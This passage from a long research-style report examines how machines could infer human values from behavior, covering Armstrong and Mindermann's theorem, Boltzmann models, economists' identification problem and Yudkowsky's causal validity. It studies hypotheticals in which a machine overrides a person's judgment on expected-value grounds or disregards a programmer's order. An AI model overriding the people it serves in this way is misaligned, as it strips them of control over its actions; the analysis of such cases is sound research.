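The left side is the value lost to needless stops, and the right side is the harm the human prevents. In Yudkowsky's example of the 100,000 worlds, p is 0.9, and programmers object to only 0.01% of Friendly actions but fail to object to 10% of unFriendly ones. If the robot treats silence as permission, asking is worthwhile whenever the harm is more than about a thousandth of the benefit.

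However, asking isn't always best when one mistake would do more harm than the other. If the robot is only 70% sure and the possible harm is still 10, asking is worth 0.7 − 3.7ε. This is negative when ε is above about 0.19, so the robot should then switch itself off rather than rely on a human who might approve something disastrous. In an emergency, though, stopping may be the more harmful mistake.

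The reply also depends on the robot's estimate of the harm. A robot with no concept of lava will set L to zero for the short path, and a robot that is certain the action is good will set 1 − p to zero. In both cases the right side of the inequality is zero, so the robot will not ask anyone who ever stops a good action by mistake. Unequal losses can make up for a poor estimate of human error, but only if the robot can represent the harm and gives it some probability. To protect against the errors Carey describes, designers would have to build in a preference for deferring that doesn't depend on this calculation.

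## Why behavior alone cannot determine values

A program could try to learn people's errors from their behavior, along with their values, rather than rely on a model of human error that might be wrong and do harm. Rohin Shah raises this possibility in an introductory note to Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* and gives the essay's answer as "Not without more assumptions." Without them, even a program that knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not separate the person's values from their mistakes.

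In his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines a program with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The program has to find a reasonable approximation of what that human wants. This is the easy version because no real program has such a table, and he thought that even this version remained wide open.

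A perfectly accurate model of a chess player would reproduce the player's blunders, so the normal machine learning standard, that a more accurate model is better, doesn't help here. A program that is supposed to do better than the human must discard some of the human's behavior, and only the error model can determine which parts. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also warns that a principled search for what the human brain optimizes would probably arrive at reproductive success, which isn't the answer anyone wants.

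### A person as a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. It has three premises:

1. The observer knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person does in every situation, and knows how the environment works. More watching would teach the observer nothing.
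2. A person consists of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π. In symbols, p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, and also every bias, false belief and bad habit.
3. The policy is the only evidence. Every pair (p, R) that yields π therefore fits the evidence perfectly.

Suppose someone always picks tea over coffee. At least three different people would do this:

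| The person | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How the planner chooses | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tea lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value | Tea |
| A tea hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value | Coffee |
| A creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea, whatever the values are | Either |

The tea hater is an odd character, but nothing in the observed choice counts against the description.

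Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 extends the example by showing that, for every policy π and reward function R, some planner maps R to π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. For example, someone who values coffee at 1 and tea at 0 will still pick tea if their planner is the habit of picking tea. Observing the policy therefore does not rule out any reward function.

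The other half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π from some reward function belongs to a planner-reward pair that fits the behavior. The tea drinker's behavior therefore excludes only planners that could never lead to tea, such as one that always picks coffee.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it exposes a gap in Bayes' rule as value learning uses it. The probability of a policy given a reward function is an average over planners:

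P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p.

This likelihood cannot be computed without P(p), the probability of each planner. Suppose an observer gives even odds to "likes tea" and "dislikes tea", and is 99% sure that a person's planner picks what they value most and not what they value least. Seeing someone take tea then makes it 99% likely that they like it. That 99% comes entirely from the observer's assumption about the planner, since the same choice would leave the odds even if the observer thought the two planners equally likely.

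Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is don't imply what ought to be. Observation alone cannot establish what counts as a value or a mistake, and they call an assumption about this a *normative assumption*. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption. Its choice probabilities depend only on β times the value of each option, so they stay the same if β and every value change sign. A modeler who infers that the tea drinker likes tea has assumed that β is positive.

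### What a wrong reading could cost

A cautious machine might accept that it can't learn the reward function, and look for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Everitt and four co-authors proved in 2017 for agents whose reward signal may be corrupt. For any policy π that the machine follows,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).

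Under some reward function, then, the machine loses at least half as much as any policy could lose under any reward function.

Suppose a reward function has the widest possible gap, G, between its best and worst policies. G is then the largest regret possible. If the machine's policy falls short of the best one by an amount a, it falls short by G − a when the sign of every reward is reversed, because the best and worst policies change places. The two shortfalls add up to G, so at least one of them is G/2 or more. Behavior excludes neither the reward function nor its reverse, so the machine can't rule out a loss of at least G/2.

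If the tea drinker values one drink at 1 and the other at −1, the largest possible regret is 2. A machine that always serves tea has a regret of 0 or 2, depending on which drink the person prefers. One that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 in both cases, and no rule can guarantee less. The bound covers every reward function, including absurd ones, so it limits what a machine can guarantee but doesn't predict how badly it will do.

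The ambiguity also arises when someone else causes the behavior. An earlier version of Armstrong's essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes an agent that presses one button every turn until an outsider presses a button marked X. The agent then switches to a different button, and switches back if the outsider presses X again. Everything the agent does is consistent with the outsider informing it about what is worth doing, but also with the outsider interfering with an agent that values only the first button.

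Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same question about manipulative advertising. A program that shows such advertisements may infer from the resulting purchases that people really like the products. But two readings predict the same purchases. Either people are rational throughout and want what they buy after seeing the advertisement, or their values never changed and the advertisement overrode their judgment.

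A machine can act on the first reading even if it assigns that reading a low probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person achieves a value of 10 if left alone. The machine could instead make the person pursue something very easy, which would be worth 100 by the new standard but only 9.5 by the old one. If the machine assigns a 1% probability to the new standard being what the person really values, overriding the person has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4. This is more than 10, so the machine overrides the person, for much the same reason that Yudkowsky's AI made its programmer crave iron.

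### What more environments can and cannot settle

The ambiguity that Ng and Russell found in optimal behavior is milder. An observer can reduce it by watching an optimal person in more environments, although this won't reveal the scale of the rewards, which doesn't affect the best policy.

If a person who always acts optimally takes the long path at the lava fork, an observer learns only that the penalty for lava is at least 2. The observer can narrow this down by varying the length of the detour. A detour of n moves is worth 10 − n, and crossing the lava is worth 7 − c, where c is the unknown penalty. If the person takes a detour of 22 moves but crosses the lava when the detour takes 24, then c is between 19 and 21. For noisy choices that follow the Boltzmann model, Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant,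 if the effects of actions differ enough between them.

Both results depend on knowing the planner. Another person might enjoy lava and each extra move, hate reaching the target, and always choose the worst option by these standards. This person would switch from the detour to the lava at exactly the same detour length. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reverse of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) in every environment, so no collection of environments can distinguish the two people.

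How much an observer learns therefore depends on how rational the observer assumes the person to be. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the reward functions that fit the evidence the *feasible set*. More feedback can shrink this set but never enlarge it, because a reward function must fit all the feedback to remain. The set's size also depends on how the observer interprets the feedback. For example, the observer can assume that an expert acts optimally, or only that the expert's policy falls short of optimal by at most some amount t.

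They also measure how uninformative feedback is for a particular task by the smallest worst-case loss any plan can guarantee. The table below applies this measure to a machine serving the tea drinker, assuming each drink has a value between 0 and 1. The calculations are original to this report.

| Assumption about the tea drinker | Reward functions that fit | Smallest loss the machine can guarantee |
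|---|---|---|
| Never errs | Tea is worth at least as much as coffee | 0 |
| Loses at most 0.3 by choosing tea | Coffee is worth at most 0.3 more than tea | 0.23 |
| May lose up to 1 by choosing tea | All of them | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the machine does best by serving tea about 77% of the time. The last row is Armstrong and Mindermann's case, where the guaranteed loss is half the largest possible loss. Watching the person choose tea a thousand more times wouldn't reduce that guaranteed loss, because each choice would also fit every reward function.

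### The economists' version of the problem

Economists have proved a related result about what Rawat and Rust call the *identification problem*, which is whether only one combination of rewards, beliefs and discount factor could have produced the observed choice probabilities. V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993, and Rust in 1994, that without further restrictions, more than one combination could have produced them.

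For example, someone who saves nothing for retirement may care little about the future, expect to die young, or get unusual pleasure from spending now. The difficulty is general, as counting the unknowns shows. In a problem with two situations and two actions, an economist observes two numbers, the probability of the first action in each situation. Explaining them involves nine unknowns: four rewards, four beliefs about where each action leads, and a discount factor.

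Rawat and Rust give a reward function that fits any noisy behavior perfectly: the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. If a person saves part of their salary in 88.1% of months, saving gets a reward of −0.13 and not saving gets −2.13. The gap is 2, so the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 reproduces the 88.1%. The same reward function works when actions have later consequences. In each situation the exponentials of the rewards add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the future is always worth zero and only the immediate reward matters.

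A person with this reward function would save because they enjoyed the act of saving. Even if the bank announced that it would confiscate all deposits, they would keep saving at the same rate, which a person saving for retirement would not do. Both reward functions fit the same past behavior, but they predict different behavior when circumstances change.

To get a single answer, economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and that the discount factor and the reward for one action in each situation are known. Rawat and Rust warn that assuming a known reward is "far from innocuous". If the assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit the behavior perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. Some researchers fix the rewards and infer the beliefs instead. In a 2025 study of professional tennis, Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers value winning the game at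 1 and losing it at 0, then inferred the servers' beliefs about their chances from how they served.

These economists still assume that people maximize expected reward given their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption as well, so their observer faces more ambiguity than the economists do.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, isn't enough to infer values from behavior. Theorem 1 alone would not trouble most scientists, because they can usually use Occam's razor to choose among explanations that fit the same data. For example, infinitely many rules fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but people expect the next number to be 10 because they prefer the simplest rule.

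Simplicity here means low *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million sevens has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, whereas a program that prints a million random digits has to contain nearly all of them. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs more probability, typically halving it for every extra bit.

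The three tea drinkers extend to any policy, however complicated:

- *Habit:* every reward is zero, and the planner simply follows the policy.
- *Maximizing:* the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account, a chess player who blunders wanted to blunder.
- *Minimizing:* the rewards are those of the maximizing account with the sign reversed, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

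Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs *degenerate*. Their proof that all three are close to the simplest possible goes as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behavior, whatever it is. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. A program for the policy therefore needs only a short instruction in addition to the program for the pair.
2. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The maximizing one, for instance, needs a test of whether an action matches the policy, and a loop that finds the action with the highest score.
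3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

With invented numbers, if the simplest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and each conversion adds at most 100, no degenerate pair takes more than 1,000,200 bits.

The same method also works on a pair that people would consider reasonable, one with the person's actual values and biases. Reversing its planner and reward function takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as complex as the original. It describes someone who hates everything the real person values and always acts against their own wishes. A machine that adopted the reversed reward function would work toward whatever the person most wants to avoid.

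Measuring running time as well as length does not change the result. The maximizing account would normally run the whole policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a small addition to the planner that recognizes this kind of reward function and runs the policy only once. The habit account takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but someone could still combine them, for instance by using habit in some situations and maximizing in others.

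### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols, and Occam's razor would then give the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, so their proofs apply only to languages in which the conversions between pairs are short. They also acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But the designer of the special language would already have to know which pair was right, and would therefore be building the normative assumption into the language.

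A subtler version of the objection is that even small differences in description length matter. If every extra bit halves the prior probability and the two minus signs add 20 bits, the reasonable pair is about a million times as probable as its reverse under the prior.

However, the notation determines which of the two pairs needs the minus signs. Many optimization programs minimize a loss instead of maximizing a reward, and in a language designed around them the reversed pair might be shorter. A difference of 20 bits would then favor the wrong answer just as strongly. In either case, the preference for the shorter pair reflects the conventions of the language and not anything about the person.

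### The part that remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest, and that the reversed pair is about as complex as the reasonable one. They conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, but describe their arguments for this as mostly qualitative. A proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and anyone who had one would probably have solved the original problem.

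One of their arguments is that a reasonable pair contains a lot of detail about mistakes. In experiments on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this bias is in every case and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail. In the habit and maximizing accounts, for example, no choice leaves the person worse off by their own standards.

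They also argue that the policy does not determine which pair is reasonable, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. In another experiment, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about lotteries, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A reasonable pair would therefore contain information about whoever was judging the person as well as about the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have tried and failed for thousands of years to find a simple account of human rationality.

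A critic replied in 2019 that these arguments don't establish the conjecture. The reasonable pair is complex, but so is human behavior. The shortest program for a person's behavior might work by representing their real values and biases and calculating the resulting behavior. Every degenerate pair contains a copy of the policy, so in that case it would also contain the reasonable pair, plus a few extra lines. Similarly, the shortest program that prints a million digits of π probably calculates π, and a short program that presented the same digits as an arbitrary list would need to contain the same calculation.

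The critic also objected that the same argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain behavior by combining a planner with a reward function. A degenerate physics might start with an empty universe and have a single law listing everything that later happens. The correct laws are complicated, and physicists still haven't found them all after centuries of searching.

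The objection to the conjecture is sound. To support the conjecture, Armstrong and Mindermann would have to show that some program that produces the behavior is shorter than any that does so using the person's values, and their arguments don't show this. The comparison with physics is less convincing. Two theories that predict the same result for every possible experiment are equally good for making predictions, but a machine that serves people also has to promote the reward function and correct for the planner's mistakes, so it matters which part of the behavior comes from the reward function and which from the planner.

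Even if the critic is right about the shortest program, the reversed pair is only a few bits longer, and its place in the ranking still depends on notation. The shortest program might also have dozens of interacting parts instead of a separate planner and reward function, and someone would then have to decide which parts a machine should serve and which it should correct.

### What people say about their own choices

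The theorem seems to ignore an obvious source of evidence, which is what people say about their values and the choices they regret. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen describes a laboratory experiment that used such evidence. Subjects first reported which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many changed their choice to fit the rule.

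The subjects' revised choices do not by themselves show that the original choices were mistakes, because speaking and reconsidering are also actions, and a complete policy already includes them. The creature of habit can say "I like tea" out of habit. In the maximizing account, the subjects wanted to break the rule when they first chose and wanted to follow it when they reconsidered. To treat the revised choice as the better guide to their values, an observer has to assume that people judge better the second time.

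This is often a sensible assumption, though a subject might revise a choice to please the experimenter. Asking the subject can't rule this out, just as Yudkowsky's AI couldn't remove its doubts about its programmers by asking them whether they were trustworthy.

An observer could also try to examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice plays poker against Bob and holds a full house, which beats anything he is likely to have. But Bob has been betting with great confidence and could conceivably have four tens. Alice calls, so the two players compare hands. She may want to win money and be judging by the probabilities of the cards, or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and be judging by his confidence. These reward functions are exact opposites, but she calls in either case. A record of how she reached the decision might show which one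 she has, if the observer knew what each part of the record meant. The theorem doesn't cover such evidence, because it isn't behavior.

### How people read one another

People often infer one another's goals, and Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can do this even when the other person fails. A passerby who sees someone pull repeatedly at a locked door understands that the person wants to get in, and may offer to help. The researchers built a program that infers goals from both successful and unsuccessful actions.

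Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people agree about what others want, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The passerby assumes that people pull at doors to open them, not because they enjoy pulling. The program by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also starts by assuming that people plan a limited distance ahead, act, and then plan again. Its success shows that a machine can infer goals after researchers have described the planner, but it isn't evidence that a machine could discover the planner and the goals together.

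People make these judgments so easily that the assumptions behind them are hard to notice. In a later talk on the theorem, Armstrong imagines a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article it should have kept. The programmer calls this a bug and fixes it. But the filter did what its code specified, and the programmer used their own values to decide that the article was not clickbait. This method works fairly well because programmers and users tend to have similar values.

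Stronger assumptions let an observer infer more, but they are also more likely to be false. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed the Boltzmann assumption to recover more than the best action. They acknowledge that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know the exact value of every option, and that people, whose minds are limited, do not.

Economists who treat people as perfectly rational also need normative assumptions. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) illustrate this with a deliberately extreme example in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*. Suppose a person always chooses cake over a painful death. She might still be happiest if someone imposed a painful death on her without giving her a choice. Her choices can't refute this, because they only show what she does when she has a choice. Economists reject the idea because they assume that what people prefer does not depend on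 whether they choose it themselves. That assumption is usually reasonable, but observed choices can't confirm it.

Kőszegi and Rabin are more optimistic than Armstrong and Mindermann about what modest assumptions can achieve. In one of their examples, a person bets on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads gives her a 55% chance of winning a dollar, and a correct bet on tails only 45%. After seeing six heads in a row, she bets on tails. Assuming she wants money and doesn't care how the coin lands, she must think the chance of tails is at least 55%. Her bet therefore reveals a false belief, which Kőszegi and Rabin attribute to the *gambler's fallacy*, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

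An economist who knows about her mistake can learn from her other choices. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she asks for the opposite. Both times she asks for blueberries if the coin lands on the side she thinks is due, so she prefers blueberries. An economist who refused to assume anything about how she feels about coins could explain both her bet and her fruit choices by a taste for changes in coin flips, and would learn nothing about which fruit she likes.

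## Whether knowing the causes of a statement removes the ambiguity

The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem knows everything a person would do, but nothing about how the person comes to do it. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 design would have more evidence, because it would study why its programmers typed what they did by questioning them, reasoning about their motives and perhaps one day scanning their brains. If two people can behave identically for different reasons, evidence about those reasons might distinguish them.

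### Two programs for the same hand of poker

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give some support to this argument. In an appendix, they write two short programs for Alice, the poker player who may want to win money or want Bob to win. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below 50%. Both programs call in the hand that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but anyone who could read the code would conclude that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob to win.

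These programs would act differently in some other hands, so a complete record of behavior could also distinguish them. In the tea drinker's case it could not, because a tea lover and a creature of habit both take tea in every situation. A brain scan might still show whether anything in the brain compares the two drinks before the person takes the tea. Evidence about causes can therefore reveal a difference that the whole policy does not.

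However, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading Alice's program in the poker example works only if its variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no variable names. Without the names, the second program computes a number from Bob's behavior and calls if the number is small. If the number is Alice's chance of winning, she wants Bob to win; if it is Bob's, she wants the money and thinks his confidence is a bluff. Renaming that variable reverses the preference we infer without changing anything that happens in her head.

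An observer could compare the number with the results of many hands. If it tends to be low when Alice loses, it is probably her own chance of winning. But this inference assumes that Alice judges her opponents fairly well, which is an assumption about her rationality.

The tea drinker's scan has the same weakness. Suppose her brain produces a stronger signal for tea than for coffee, and her hand moves toward whichever drink has the stronger signal. The same circuit could mean that the signal is liking and she chooses the drink she likes most, or that it is loathing and she chooses the drink she loathes most.

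### Why more causes do not settle how to read them

The theorem's proof carries over to evidence about causes, although Armstrong and Mindermann do not state this version. Let h be the complete causal history of a person, down to the last neuron. Let g be a *reading rule*, which turns such a history into a reward function:

g(h) = R.

For any history h and any reward function R, some reading rule maps h to R. For example, one rule returns R for every history. The history alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

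Once someone has chosen a sensible reading rule, they can use more knowledge of h to distinguish people who behave alike, which they could not do from behavior alone. But no amount of knowledge of h determines which rule to use.

In a forum discussion, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that it would help only if someone also had a function that took a snapshot of the brain and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. The argument about reading rules supports that guess.

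Anatomy alone does not provide the function. Suppose a scan finds two systems that receive information from the senses, and both feed a third system that selects actions. The wiring does not show which of the two holds beliefs and which holds preferences. A researcher could add the rule that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. This rule is reasonable, but it comes from what people already mean by the words, and it sometimes fails, since someone may hold a false belief for life and tire of blueberries in a week.

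The researcher could also choose whichever division of the brain best predicts what the person does. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* objects that predicting people is a different task from working out which of their preferences to satisfy. Even under a division that predicts behavior very well, a compulsion can still count as a wish.

Philosophers met this problem when they asked what makes an interpretation of a person correct. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including what causes what, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis thinks even this interpreter needs principles that connect the physical facts to Karl's mind. One, the principle of charity, is to represent Karl as believing and desiring what the interpreter thinks he ought to, while allowing for errors that his evidence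 and training would explain. Another is to look for beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. Donald Davidson took a similar view, and Jackman quotes him as holding that nothing a person said or did could justify attributing an obviously contradictory belief to them. Lewis regards his principles as part of what "belief" and "desire" mean, so an interpreter who rejected them would be talking about something else. He also said that if someone proved that two different interpretations fit all the known principles perfectly, that would show a principle was still missing. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are less hopeful. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, they argue that existing theories of rational choice either leave several interpretations open, do not apply to ordinary people, or need information that the interpreter cannot get. On either view, the interpreter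 has to assume some rationality before learning anything about Karl himself.

### Asking the programmer

Unlike a record of her brain, a programmer can explain her reasons. But her explanations are also behavior, so the theorem covers them too. Yudkowsky recognizes that such explanations have no special authority. He writes that once the AI has found the unstated reasons behind an anchor, those reasons become ordinary information about humans, with as much or as little effect as a direct statement.

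Her answers may also depend on how the AI asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which people assessed their own values differently when the order of the questions changed, and later research on how people are partly blind to their own biases. An AI that relied on the programmer's view of herself would need to decide which of her possible answers to trust.

Yudkowsky planned to teach the AI to sort valid causes from extraneous ones by starting with typing errors. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly", corrects the word to "Friendly" and explains that her finger slipped. The AI learns to distinguish the intention behind a sentence from an accident that changed it during typing. The next lessons cover beliefs that later evidence has clearly refuted.

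In each lesson, the programmer identifies the mistake. The AI also starts with a rule that later statements usually override earlier ones. Without this rule, the same keystrokes would fit a programmer who meant "Fierndly" and then wrongly corrected it.

People disagree about which of their moral principles are mistakes, though nobody would dispute the spelling. Yudkowsky says the AI must eventually learn that a programmer's ideas are valid because she reaches them by valid rules of thought, not merely because she has them. The AI then needs to know which rules are valid.

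### The standard in the programmers' own philosophy

Yudkowsky answers that the standard comes from the human philosophy that produced the AI, including people's own views about which influences on their thinking are valid. In his 2002 message, he argued that all humans share the traits on which this philosophy should rest, relying on an argument by the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides that complex adaptations are almost always common to a whole species. He did not specify the traits.

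The 2001 document also explains how to settle some disagreements about fairness. In its example, one child wants a whole candy bar and another wants to split it evenly. Yudkowsky argues that giving the first child three-quarters would not be a fair compromise, because an even split was already fair. If 95% of humanity agrees on such a basic point, he would let the majority decide.

Yudkowsky's standard is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. An AI can learn by watching people that they rationalize and that they disapprove of rationalizing, but not that the disapproval should take precedence. Another AI could observe the same behavior and treat the rationalizations as people's real philosophy and the disapproval as good manners.

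Yudkowsky resolves the ambiguity by requiring the AI to start with the belief that altruism is good and rationalization is bad. He writes, "It shouldn't even matter where this belief comes from, so long as it's there."

Yudkowsky comes close to the theorem's conclusion in another passage. The *physicalist perspective*, as he calls it, describes the world purely as causes and effects, without calling anything true or desirable. He writes, "It doesn't seem possible to bootstrap directly from the physicalist perspective to validity." He says people would like a meaning of life that they could explain to a rock. Without one, an AI that lost its whole philosophy could not rebuild it from a stored record of what its programmers had said and done. He hopes such an AI would have no goals left and would shut down in an orderly way.

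The theorem rules out the hope that an AI could learn what people value just by tracing the causes of their statements far enough back. It does not refute causal validity, because Yudkowsky never claimed that an AI could do without a starting philosophy.

The design can instead be read as proposing the normative assumption that the motives to keep are those people would keep if they examined them by their own principles. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer the rest. This assumption is short, and programmers could state it without listing every human bias, but nobody has made it precise. Yudkowsky's renormalization resembles *reflective equilibrium*, a philosophical method in which people adjust their principles and judgments until the two agree. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that method among earlier attempts to identify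 what people value, all of which they consider underdefined and disputed.

Armstrong also looks at causes in his later research. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, he starts from simple preferences, such as A over B, and connects each one to the mental model the person was using when they expressed it. Preferences about other preferences help determine how to combine them. Someone still has to choose the procedure for combining them, and that choice is another normative assumption.

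### An order never to wake patients

An invented example shows where the two approaches differ. A programmer tells a hospital's medicine robot never to wake patients for a dose. She has three reasons: she cares about the patients' rest, she believes every dose can wait until morning, and she dislikes being called in at night, which happens whenever the robot wakes someone. Her belief about the doses is false, because a late dose of one antibiotic can let an infection return.

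Under causal validity, the AI traces the order to these three causes and replaces the false belief with the truth. It concludes it should wake patients for the antibiotic and let them sleep through doses that can wait. Few people would object, and the programmer would probably be grateful. This correction still assumes she wants patients to rest for their own good. If she simply liked quiet wards, learning about the antibiotic would give her no reason to change the order.

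The programmer's dislike of night work is harder to classify. The robot could treat it as a selfish motive that distorted her judgment, or as a legitimate interest, since hospital staff need rest too. Suppose waking a patient does 1 point of harm to the patient through lost rest and causes 2 points of trouble for the programmer. If her dislike is only a selfish motive, the robot should wake the patient when a late dose would do more than 1 point of harm. If it is a legitimate interest, the threshold is 3 points.

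| Medicine | Harm if the dose is late | If her dislike doesn't count (waking costs 1) | If it counts (waking costs 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 10 | Wake the patient | Wake the patient |
| Painkiller | 2 | Wake the patient | Let the patient sleep |
| Vitamin | 0.5 | Let the patient sleep | Let the patient sleep |

Only the painkiller depends on how the AI classifies the dislike. A brain scan might show how strong the dislike was and whether she would have given the same order without it, but it would not show whether her trouble should count. If the AI asked her, she might say that it shouldn't because she was embarrassed to admit otherwise.

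Yudkowsky's shapers do not settle the case either. Moral symmetry implies that her comfort matters no more than anyone else's, but it could still matter. He also expects selfish wishes to cancel out across humanity, but the AI would still have to decide how to describe her feeling. The same feeling could be behind both "I don't want to work tonight," which would cancel out, and "Nobody should have to work at night without a good reason," which would not, because most people would agree with it.

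### What a Boltzmann learner would infer

A robot that uses the Boltzmann model does not look for the reasons behind the order. In the antibiotic example, suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the programmer counts a late dose as a loss of 10 points and that she doesn't mind one. The robot knows that she counts waking a patient as a loss of 3 points, but it assumes that she knows what a late dose does.

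If she minds late antibiotics, waking patients is better by 7 points, and with β = 1 she would order the robot never to wake them about once in 1,100 cases. If she doesn't mind, letting them sleep is better by 3 points, and she would give the order 95.3% of the time. After hearing the order, the robot is 99.9% sure that she doesn't mind late antibiotics.

The mistake can also affect decisions the order doesn't cover. A robot that only obeyed the order would withhold the antibiotic only from sleeping patients. The Boltzmann learner also assigns almost no harm to a late dose at noon, so it might postpone one to save a nurse a walk.

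Assuming that she is less rational would help in this case. With β = 0.1, the robot would still assign a 37% chance that she minds late doses. The expected harm of a late dose would then be 3.7 points, more than the 3 points lost by waking the patient. But a robot with a β this low would learn very little from her sound orders.

A better remedy is to model her false belief, as Lang and Forré propose for people who evaluate an AI's behavior. If the robot knows she thinks the dose can wait, it expects her to give the order 95.3% of the time whether or not she minds the harm. The order is then no evidence of how much she minds, so the odds stay even. The expected harm of a late dose is 5 points, so the robot wakes the patient. This is the same correction that causal validity makes, but the robot makes it only because its initial estimate of the chance that she minds was above 30%.

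Neither version of the robot can tell from this order how much of the 3-point cost is the patient's lost rest and how much is the programmer's trouble. Either could learn more from her orders on nights when someone else was on call. If she let the robot wake patients on those nights, her dislike of night work probably influenced the original order. The Boltzmann model would treat that dislike as part of what she values, because it counts any steady influence on her choices as reward. Under causal validity, the AI could at least consider whether she would want that influence removed.

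| | Causal validity | Boltzmann model | Belief model of Lang and Forré |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | Statements, the reasons for them, answers to questions and, in principle, brain scans | Choices, including orders and comparisons | Evaluators' scores and a model of what they believe |
| Errors expected | Slips, false beliefs, rationalization and bad design | Random errors, which are rarer when more is at stake | False beliefs about what the AI did |
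| What it corrects | The AI's goals and, if necessary, its architecture | The estimate of the reward function | The estimate of the evaluator's values |
| Source of the standard | The programmers' philosophy, which the AI learns and revises | The assumption that people tend to choose what they value more | The assumption that scores reflect what evaluators value in what they believe happened |
| Does an algorithm exist? | No | Yes, and developers use it widely | The mathematics exists, but the paper does not test it |

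Inverse reward design falls between causal validity and the plain Boltzmann model because researchers built one cause of error into it, namely that the designer had a particular environment in mind. To do the same for causal validity in the hospital, someone would have to write a rule for whether the programmer's dislike of night work counts.
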